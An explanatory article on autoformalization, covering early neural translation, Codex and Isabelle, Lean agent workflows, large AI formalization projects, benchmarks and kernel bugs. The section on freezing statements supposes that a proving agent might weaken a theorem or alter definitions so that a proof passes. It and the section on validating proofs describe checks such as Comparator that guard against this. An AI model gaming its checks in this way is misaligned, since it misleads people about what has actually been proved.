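# Autoformalization: translating informal mathematics and specifications into formal languages

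## What autoformalization is and how it was first tried

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. The term also covers translating requirements, such as a description of what a program must do. A translation may cover a theorem's statement, its proof, or both. The target language belongs to a proof assistant, a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs and checking them step by step. The best-known early experiment used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and most later work uses Lean.

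*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with a small theorem in Lean. The user first defines the natural numbers (each is either zero or the successor of another) and addition, then formally states that 0 + n = n for every n. The user writes the proof separately, starting with the statement as a goal and entering commands called tactics, such as one to argue by induction on n. Lean replaces the goal with simpler ones, here the case of zero and the step from one number to the next, and the user continues until no goals remain.

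Tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs, so users rely on the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant that checks every finished proof. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI for formal mathematics, that this check shows only that a proof establishes one exact formal statement, given the system's logic, axioms and library, and not that the statement is the theorem somebody had in mind. A formal statement can compile, meaning that the proof assistant accepts it, and still be false, or be true but about something else. It is faithful only if it means the same as the informal text.

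Formalizing mathematics by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, took over 20 person-years, according to *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019). Formalizing also requires programming skills that few mathematicians want to learn. Papers rely on textbooks for "basic terminology", so whoever formalizes a paper has to find those definitions, compare them with the ones in the formal library, and write new ones where they differ.

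### Translation without paired texts

The idea of automating this work is old. John McCarthy proposed the computer checking of mathematical proofs in 1961, and Donald Simon (1990) and Claus Zinn (2004) tried in their doctoral theses to turn natural-language proofs into checkable ones. Szegedy judges that none of these efforts produced even partly useful solutions.

Machine learning approaches to autoformalization lacked training data. A program that translates French into English can learn from many sentences that exist in both languages, but almost no such pairs exist for informal and formal mathematics. In *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*, Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) created pairs by translating formal text into ordinary language, which is called informalization. They used existing software to turn formal sentences from the library of Mizar,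 a proof assistant under development since 1973, into LaTeX, the notation in which mathematicians typeset papers. This produced about a million aligned pairs. After training on 947,231 of them, the best network reproduced the Mizar original exactly for 65.73% of 105,247 test sentences.

That number should be discounted somewhat, because more than half of the test sentences (54.3%) also occurred in the training data. One intermediate configuration scored 57.68% overall but only 37.64% on sentences that were not in its training data. A program also generated the LaTeX, so it was far more regular than anything a person writes. However, some correct translations failed the exact-match test because they were worded differently. *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar* (Wang and Kaliszyk, 2019) later compared three translation models, including unsupervised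 ones, which do not need aligned pairs.

### Szegedy's proposal

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, wanted to use autoformalization to build a machine that could reason about anything. The published paper, Szegedy (2020), describes autoformalization as a path to "sophisticated, general purpose reasoning in all domains of mathematics and computer science". The details that follow come from the paper's July 2019 draft.

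Szegedy argues that a reasoning system should learn to read mathematics written in natural language. A prover that worked only with formal statements would need a wide range of them to train and test on, and people have formalized only a tiny part of mathematics. Somebody would have to formalize each new subject by hand before the prover could work on it. The prover could instead invent its own problems, as AlphaZero learned go by playing against itself, but then it would need some measure of which theorems are interesting, and nobody has one. It might also develop a web of definitions that people could not decipher. The existing literature solves all these problems because it is a huge stock of statements that humans already found worth proving.

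Szegedy also expected translation and proving to improve each other. A stronger prover can fill larger gaps in an informal argument, and a better translator supplies more statements for the prover to train on. He therefore thought it easier to build one system that does both than to build either alone.

The obvious design joins a translator to a prover. The translator proposes several formal versions of a sentence, the prover tries to prove or refute each, and the system keeps a version that is true without being trivial. Szegedy names four ways in which autoformalization could fail:

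1. The initial translator is too weak to start the feedback loop.
2. The filter on translations is too lax, so the translator trains on its own mistakes and gets steadily worse.
3. The translator produces many false statements that nobody can ever verify, and progress stalls.
4. The system masters one area of mathematics and never carries over to the next.

To make these less likely, he proposed that the translator should only predict roughly where the right formal statement lies, instead of writing it. The prediction is an embedding, a list of numbers that places a statement in a space where statements of similar meaning are close together.

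The process begins with an image of a page. Szegedy preferred images to text because much of the meaning is in formulas and diagrams, and because human readers also work from the page as it looks. One neural network, a, maps the page p to a point in the space. A second network, e, maps formal statements into the same space, and might learn to do this by predicting which theorems are useful in proving which others. If t(p) is a correct formalization of the page, training should bring a(p) close to e(t(p)), although t(p) is not available at the start.

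The system then searches for it, starting from theorems that already have proofs and applying rules of inference, each of which yields another true statement. A third network guides the choice of rules towards the target points. This network is relatively easy to train, because any statement the search reaches can be treated afterwards as its target. When the search finds a nontrivial statement near a target point, the system pairs that statement with the page and uses the pair to retrain the first network. The retrained network predicts better targets for the next round of search, and the cycle repeats.

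Every candidate in this design comes with a proof, so the system cannot accept a false statement, but it can accept a true one that lies near the target and means something else. Szegedy calls the filtering of candidates one of the weakest points of the plan and offers some rules of thumb, such as rejecting a candidate if it is very long or if the prover can establish it without the results that the text cites, or translating it back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original. The other weak point is getting the system started, for which he suggested a hand-made dictionary for the library's definitions (fewer than a thousand) and automatic informalization of the kind used for Mizar. The draft hardly discusses another limitation, which is that the search has to reach a theorem by forward steps before the system can formalize it, so hard theorems stay out of reach even when the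 source text states them plainly.

The emphasis had changed by the time Szegedy presented the idea at a conference in July 2020. The slides, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (Szegedy, 2020), list pretraining large models on all available mathematics as the first idea and images as the last.

### Codex and the competition problems

Two years later, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Szegedy, made the subject practical. The researchers took language models already trained on text and code, mainly OpenAI's Codex and Google's PaLM, showed them a few worked translations into Isabelle, and asked for the next one. They used no images, embedding targets or forward search. There was little reason to expect good results, because the largest library of Isabelle proofs came to 180 megabytes, at most 0.18% of Codex's training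 data, and text that paired Isabelle with ordinary language hardly existed.

One test was a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for all n. Codex produced this:

```
theorem
  fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"
  assumes "∀n. f (f n) = n + 1987"
  shows False
```

The translation is correct, and it took more than replacing words with symbols. The English claim that something does not exist became an Isabelle statement that assumes it does exist, with a contradiction as the goal to prove.

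Codex failed on a much easier problem, which gives a linear function f with f(6) − f(2) = 12 and asks for f(12) − f(2), which is 30. It copied the two equations correctly but wrote the linearity condition as `linear f`, as though Isabelle already had a concept of that name with the right meaning. Wu and colleagues treat the name as Codex's invention. Even if a library does define it, the usual meaning in linear algebra requires f(0) = 0, while the school problem allows any straight line. Wu and colleagues then added one more example to the prompt, about where a line crosses the x-axis. The example did not contain the words "linear function", but with it Codex wrote the condition out as f(x) = ax + b for all x.

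Model size also affected the quality of translations. On a problem about schoolgirls who line up in rows of eight with seven left over, the largest PaLM model (540 billion parameters) correctly wrote that n leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8. The 64-billion-parameter model incorrectly wrote that the number of girls equals one eighth of itself plus seven.

For a broader measure, the authors drew 150 problems at random from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, in equal parts from algebra, number theory and intermediate algebra. They gave Codex ten worked examples and appended the answer to each question so that there was a proposition to state. On inspection, 38 of the 150 translations (25.3%) were perfect. The failures fall into the following types, whose counts add up to more than 112 because some translations failed in more than one way.

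| Type of failure | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept not matched to its formal counterpart | 46 | "Smallest" left out of "smallest four-digit multiple of 47" |
| Function wrongly applied | 35 | A newly defined operation written between its arguments, where Isabelle wants it in front |
| Missing or inconsistent assumption | 26 | A divisor dropped from an equation about walking speed |
| Incomplete or unclear problem text | 26 | One equation with a fraction split into two equations |
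| Syntax or type error | 20 | A whole-number index that Isabelle took to be a real number |
| Definition absent from Isabelle | 15 | The condition that two numbers are palindromes left out |

Most of these are errors of meaning, which a proof assistant cannot detect. The statement about multiples of 47 compiles, but it means that every four-digit multiple of 47 equals 1034, which is false because 1081 is also one.

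People missed such errors too. The preprint's appendix lists as perfect a translation of a problem in which Annie and Barbara meet halfway and then walk 5 units up to Charlie. In the formal version, Annie's and Barbara's distances to Charlie add up to 5, but they actually add up to about 34. One of the worked examples in the prompt has a similar flaw. The problem asks for the minimum value of an expression, but the formal version includes only the claim that the value is at least 4, and omits that it can equal 4. That example may have contributed to Codex's trouble with "smallest" and "greatest". The 25.3% figure is best treated as approximate, and is perhaps a little too high.

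### Training a prover on the translations

Wu and colleagues then used Codex's translations despite their errors. Codex translated 3,908 problems from the same three subjects, and 3,363 of the results (86%) were syntactically correct. This is far higher than the share of faithful translations in the hand-checked sample, which was 25.3%.

The 3,363 statements served as exercises for a separate model, a 700-million-parameter prover trained on 2.49 million steps of human-written Isabelle proofs. The method was expert iteration, in which a prover trains repeatedly on proofs it has found itself. In the first round, the prover searched for proofs of all the exercises and found 782. The researchers trained it on those, and the improved version found 1,011. They then retrained the original prover on everything collected so far.

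They measured the gain on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems that people had formalized by hand, half of them reserved for testing. The prover's score on the test half rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after the first round and to 35.2% after the second, a total gain of about 13 problems out of 244. (The paper's abstract gives the starting point as 29.6%, the earlier record held by a different system.) miniF2F is no longer much of a test. Jiang and colleagues list a score of 99.6% from July 2025, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that each of four recent provers solves the same 83.2% of the problems.

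Most of the exercises were mistranslated, but they could still help because a mistranslated statement can be true and provable. In the problem about walking speed, Jack climbs a hill at x² − 11x − 22 miles per hour, and Jill covers x² − 3x − 54 miles in x + 6 hours at the same speed. Codex forgot to divide by x + 6, set the two expressions equal, and concluded that x = 4. In the original problem x is 13, and 4 is the speed. The formal statement is still true, because its one equation does give x = 4, and a prover can learn from its proof as well as from any other.

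The prover probably proved many other mistranslations. If about a quarter of the 3,908 translations were faithful, there were roughly 990 faithful statements, and the prover proved 1,011 statements in total. Few of those could be mistranslations unless it proved nearly all the faithful ones, which is unlikely for a system that solved about a third of miniF2F. Szegedy had warned that a translator could get worse by training on its own errors, but that could not happen here because Codex stayed fixed and only the prover learned. Mistranslations are tolerable only for training the prover, since a proof that x = 4 does not help someone who wants Jack and Jill's problem formalized.

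Codex did better in the reverse direction, from formal mathematics to English. An Isabelle expert picked 38 formal theorems, lemmas and definitions from more advanced mathematics for it to translate. Wu and colleagues judged 29 of the translations (76%) more or less correct, though by a looser standard that allowed slips a reader could fix from context. They counted as wrong a version of the central limit theorem that left out the assumption of identical distributions. They thought they could create the missing paired data by informalizing existing libraries, then train a translator on the result.

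Advanced mathematics was harder to formalize than the competition problems. When asked to formalize the theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact, Codex confused a product of topological spaces with a product of numbers. Its version of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem omitted the condition that the function maps the set into itself, without which the theorem is false. It got one statement exactly right, that a closed path winds around a point a whole number of times. Isabelle's library already contained the definitions for all these statements. A research paper introduces its own definitions, which a translator has to formalize and keep available while translating everything that depends on them. The models of 2022 could process a few thousand words at a time, and Wu and colleagues concluded that formalizing entire theories would need new ideas.

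## Formalizing a theorem or a paper in Lean

After 2022 most work moved from Isabelle to Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as the main reason for choosing Lean, since its more than two million lines cover most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate mathematics. From 2023 to 2025 researchers either prompted general language models, as Wu and colleagues had done, or trained specialized ones. Many of these systems translated a statement in one pass and left the proof to a separate prover. Shafto, in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, slides from February 2026, noted that the progress of 2025 still depended on people who corrected the translations and worked out the proofs. During 2026 general coding agents took over. These are language models that can edit files and run programs, so they can write Lean, compile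 it, read the errors and try again. A writer for the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that by September nobody needed to write Lean by hand, just as nobody needed to write Python by hand.

The compiler's errors are essential to this. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of theorems from advanced courses and textbooks, gave two models the formal statement and informal proof of 230 theorems and allowed a single answer without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 6 of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash proved 3. With tools and the chance to revise, they proved 163 and 148. In a smaller test on 72 theorems, removing the Mathlib search tool made little difference because the models could still search the files. Removing both ways of running Lean cut Sol's score from 43 or 44 to 4, and Gemini's from 36–38 to 1.

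### The procedure

*Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) presents a full procedure, which Armstrong published because colleagues did not believe that the work had become easy. In the preceding two or three weeks, he and his collaborators had formalized seven results and papers. One was the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which shows that certain solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down only on a very small set of points in space and time. That project took about 48 hours and produced 414,000 lines of Lean.

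1. Collect the sources. Armstrong makes a private GitHub repository (a shared folder with a version history) and puts in several papers that prove the theorem in different ways. An agent installs Lean, Mathlib and Armstrong's skill files, which are written instructions for organizing a large Lean project.
2. Write a proof outline. The agent in charge, called the orchestrator, was Claude Opus 5.5. Armstrong told it to find the proof that would be most convenient to formalize, using a GPT-6 Astra agent for the research and a second Opus agent to audit the findings. A cheaper Claude model, Sonnet, then wrote the outline. Someone who already has a detailed paper can skip this step.
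3. Build a dependency graph. This is a map of the whole proof in which each node is a statement and each arrow shows that one statement is used to prove another.
4. Write and freeze the key statements. The agents write the main theorems and the most important propositions and lemmas in Lean, and after that no agent may change them.
5. Hand out the lemmas. The orchestrator could use up to four Sonnet agents and eight agents running GPT-6 Luna, a very cheap model that gets about 80% of the work right. Stronger models repair the rest, and the orchestrator could move up to two of the Luna agents to GPT-6.1 Sol for difficult parts.
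6. Audit the results. Armstrong gave this job to Sonnet agents.

A person still has to read the final statement. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), point out that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check formalizations of his own papers with confidence.

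To start, Armstrong recommends the $200 version of a Claude or ChatGPT subscription, and ideally both. Running twelve agents costs more, and he has several subscriptions. Agents that compile Lean in parallel also need many processors and a lot of memory, so he runs them on a server, where they keep working after he closes his laptop. The same procedure works on a smaller machine with fewer agents.

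Liehr and colleagues describe a simpler way to formalize a single paper, using a basic set of prompts. The prompts are for any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from what Mathlib covers. When they began in February and March 2026, they had to design special workflows and connect extra tools, most of which they now consider unnecessary. Formalizing Armstrong's 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean.

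### Why the statements come first

Liehr and colleagues introduce Lean statements with a familiar inequality: the geometric mean of two nonnegative numbers is at most their arithmetic mean. With the names changed, it looks like this:

```
theorem mean_ineq (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces two real numbers and the assumptions that neither is negative. The conclusion follows the colon, and the proof follows `:=`. Here the proof is `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. The agent has to replace it with a real proof.

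An agent that cannot prove a theorem could make it easier if it is also allowed to edit the statement. For example, it could add the assumption that x = y, which would make the theorem trivial, and Lean would still accept the result. Changing a definition that the statement uses can have the same effect and is harder to notice. *LeanFlow Poster*, which describes a workflow for Lean agents, therefore separates stating a theorem from proving it. People or reviewing agents first settle what each statement means, and the automated prover may then add helper lemmas but may not change the statement. Arnal and colleagues enforce a similar rule with Comparator, a program that checks a finished proof against an untouched copy of the original statement and definitions.

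Freezing also lets agents work in parallel. One agent can use a lemma that another has not yet proved, as long as the lemma's statement stays the same. *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system for formalizing whole research papers, relies on this. Its developers tried it on 20 papers in mathematical optimization, corrected the output by hand, and released 110,910 lines of Lean.

A false or badly worded statement wastes the effort of every agent that builds on it. Large projects therefore need to review statements before proving starts, and need a way to correct any that turn out to be wrong.

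### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year project to formalize a proof in Lean. In August 2026, Anthropic completed a formalization in 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another community project.

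The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful one used Prove2Me, a platform built by Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha (DAPLab, Columbia University, 2026). Prove2Me stores the dependency graph outside any agent's memory. Each node has a formal statement, a plain-language description that helps other agents find it, and a proof in a separate file. Agents use the graph to choose what to prove next, and they can prove a theorem from the statements it depends on before those have been proved.

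Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. They caught several false ones early but also made mistakes. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, which another refuted by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Two days earlier, agents had found a false statement in one branch of the proof, corrected it and completed the whole branch in less than three hours. Statements could therefore change during the run through an explicit correction, but not because a prover was stuck.

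Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so the team rechecked the whole tree afterwards. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checking programs accepted it. During the run, an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 generated about six billion output tokens (the units of text a model writes), far more than a personal subscription allows. In a smaller experiment, however, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude plans over three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

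### The classification of finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a complete formalization of 43.1 million lines. The agents started from a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published as an interactive map in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The blueprint had 108 milestones, which the project split into about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

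In an earlier effort, between January and August 2026, a team from Tsinghua and Warwick universities used a workflow called FormaTheoria to formalize four major theorems on the way to the classification. One of them, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years to formalize by hand, according to 韩 (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

Axiom also found mistakes in the published proofs. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 places needed a noteworthy departure from the published record. The most serious mistake concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Huxiu reports that a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof is false and that the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to fill the gap with a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976, and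 the classification still stands.

### How often agents succeed

AutoformBench gives a better idea of how often formalization fails than successful projects do. Arnal and colleagues took 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT courses, and chose theorems that Mathlib does not directly cover. Experts with at least a PhD wrote the formal statements, and other experts reviewed them. The agent received the statement, the definitions behind it and the informal proof, and could spend up to $200 per task.

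| Model | Tasks solved (of 341) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% |

The models mostly found the same tasks hard. All nine solved the same 129 tasks, none solved 59 others, and GPT-6 Astra failed only one task that another model solved. Difficulty depended mainly on how much an agent had to build before it could prove the theorem, and little on the field of mathematics. Of Astra's accepted solutions, 93% use auxiliary lemmas and 73% introduce new definitions, and this supporting material makes up 94% of the proof code. The longer Astra's solution to a task was, the fewer models solved that task.

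Retrying a task with the same model rarely helps, since Sol and Gemini each got the same result in all three runs on 69 of 72 tasks. The informal proof also helped little. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it. Strong models apparently have enough mathematical knowledge to find a proof themselves once an expert has written the formal statement.

*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole translation, including whether a model can write that statement, which AutoformBench does not test. Its 771 problems are 700 theorems with long proofs from the Mizar library and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. A system receives the theorem and proof in English and has to write both in Lean. To count as correct, an answer must compile with a complete proof, and two language models must judge that it states the right theorem. Each judge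 compares the Lean text with the reference formalization, and an English back-translation with the original English. The score is the share of problems on which at least one of four attempts passes.

AIProver combines an open-weight model of 119 billion parameters with a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. Training alternates between the two. A coding agent rewrites the harness and keeps changes that raise the score, and then reinforcement learning improves the model inside the new harness. The reward is higher for a correct statement with an incomplete proof (0.50) than for a complete proof of the wrong theorem (0.30).

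| System | Compiles | Right theorem, complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code (Opus 5) | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

AIProver thus works best as a specialist assistant to a general coding agent. With Claude Code it cost $1.55 per attempt, against $2.03 for Numina-Lean-Agent, an earlier Lean harness. The 79.8% probably overstates what a user would get, because it is based on the best of four attempts, and a user without a reference formalization would not know which one to keep. A coding agent also wrote the English versions of the Mizar theorems, which may be tidier than a mathematician's prose. Results varied by field, from 95% in ring and group theory to 71% in logic and related subjects.

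### A one-off check or a reusable library

Anyone starting a formalization has to decide what it is for. Liehr and colleagues write for mathematicians who want to know that a result is correct. For that purpose, the code only has to compile and prove the intended theorem. A library also needs general definitions and maintainable code, because other people will build on it. Agents are weaker at this. Jana and colleagues cite an expert review of one formalization, which found that Claude repaired individual proofs well but wrote poor definitions and interfaces. Anthropic acknowledges that its Fermat code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

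*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) objects to producing such code in bulk, arguing that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so the value of formalizing it has to come from later uses of the code, such as generalizing the theorem or connecting it with other fields.

Avigad and colleagues' main example is Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing in higher dimensions. A team was already formalizing it when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI formalization in February 2026. The team kept working on the 8-dimensional result and found that cleaning up the generated code was not worth the effort, so it discarded the code and did the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues think the Fermat code will probably have little lasting value either, and Buzzard is continuing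 to formalize a more modern proof. They worry that a rushed effort could waste millions of dollars and discourage good research, and they consider a bad formalization of known results worse than none.

Buzzard had been more positive in a comment to Anthropic, calling such code "robust enough to be built upon" and noting that the proof has many layers. The layers show that agents can build on one another's code, but not that mathematicians will want to. The objection is weaker for the classification of finite simple groups, because formalizing it exposed a real gap in an accepted argument, and that discovery is useful even if nobody reads the 43.1 million lines again.

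The objection is much weaker for a new paper, because the author does not yet know whether the result is correct. Taylor uses formalization to set checkpoints. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely independent parts, and a mistake in one can undermine the rest. Checking each part in Lean lets the authors take more risks with the next. More than a dozen mathematicians in Taylor's field have now formalized papers. Lee, who works on the sphere-packing project, likewise recommends in *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) formalizing a proof one is unsure of to see whether the argument breaks. Avigad and colleagues accept that correctness can matter in its own right. They credit the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with removing most doubt about a result whose informal proof is mostly incomprehensible.

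Lee also gives an example of reuse. Mathematicians had formalized a theorem of Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao with a bound of 2K¹². When somebody later improved the exponent to 11, largely by changing one constant, updating the formal proof looked fairly easy. That was a careful project led by people, and Taylor agrees that such work may give the deepest understanding of a theorem. Taylor also describes a middle course, in which a person guides the definitions and statements and AI writes the rest. David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to build a library for Banach lattices, a branch of analysis, and had the core theory in place within two months.

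## Checking that the formal text says what the original says

Announcements of new theorems now often add that the proof is checked in Lean. Kevin Buzzard explains how to judge this claim in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions about the code, especially if AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
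3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can largely automate the last three, but the first needs a reader who knows the mathematics and enough Lean to understand a formal statement.

### Reading the statement

Buzzard gives an attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem that, with the names changed, looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
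  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

A Lean statement that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in the natural numbers compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The original theorem is about positive integers.

Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would probably be discovered once an agent tried. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the formal version required x, y and z to be positive but had n = 4 in place of 3 ≤ n. Fermat himself proved that statement, and Lean would accept the proof even though nearly all of the theorem is missing.

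In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Lean code accompanies 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases it does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

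The amount of reading varies enormously. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof takes 17 million lines of Lean, but the statement takes only two, because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. Slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
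```

In words, the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a page on a website written by AI models, tests each condition by removing it. Without the first condition the statement is false, because zeta is zero at every negative even number. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes an artificial value. Zeta is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives about −0.977 there because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. David Loeffler, who built it with Michael Stoll, first announced the statement without this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the artificial value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been trivially false. Since the value is not 0, the condition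 makes no difference.

The classification of finite simple groups requires far more reading. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

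This evidence is stronger against some errors than others. If a definition wrongly left a finite simple group off the list, the theorem that every such group is on the list would be false, and the proof would fail. But if a definition was too broad and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true, and the proof could succeed.

### Compiling the code and comparing the statement

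Compiling a very large project can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

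Code can also stop compiling when Lean changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that support claims on the same website. Two of the files no longer compiled under the current version of Lean, and only one of the 25 sets of instructions for checking the files specified which version to use. Anyone publishing a formalization should state which version of Lean it needs.

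A file can compile without proving its main theorem. A lemma may contain `sorry`, or the author may have added an axiom that assumes the difficult part. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The list should contain at most the three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing.

Lean also lets a file change its own notation, so a theorem can look like the intended one and mean something else. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a stricter check for proofs that may be malicious, a category in which it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator, the program that AutoformBench uses, then checks three things:

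- The submitted theorem matches the trusted statement exactly, including every definition it uses.
- The proof depends only on permitted axioms.
- Every kernel the user has selected accepts the proof.

Lean users checked a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis against the original within about a day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

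### Bugs in the kernel

All these checks rely on the kernel, and in 2026 people found several bugs in Lean's. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even or replace n with 3n + 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's creator explains in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, that the kernel skipped a check on certain complicated type definitions, which made it possible to prove any statement. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving the report.

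More worryingly, the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both that bug and the one in Lean's kernel. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. However, when an OpenAI researcher used a specialized AI to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught all the bugs the AI found. Checking a proof with two kernels is safer than checking it with one, but users need current versions of both.

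Lean now also comes with verified kernels, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote the first, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming set theory is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust as con-ron. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which is somewhat circular, but an error would have to get through several different programs to matter. Users can run all the kernels with `lake check --paranoid`.

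These kernels are fast enough for the largest proofs. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80. The con-leche version that came with Lean could not process one type definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version.

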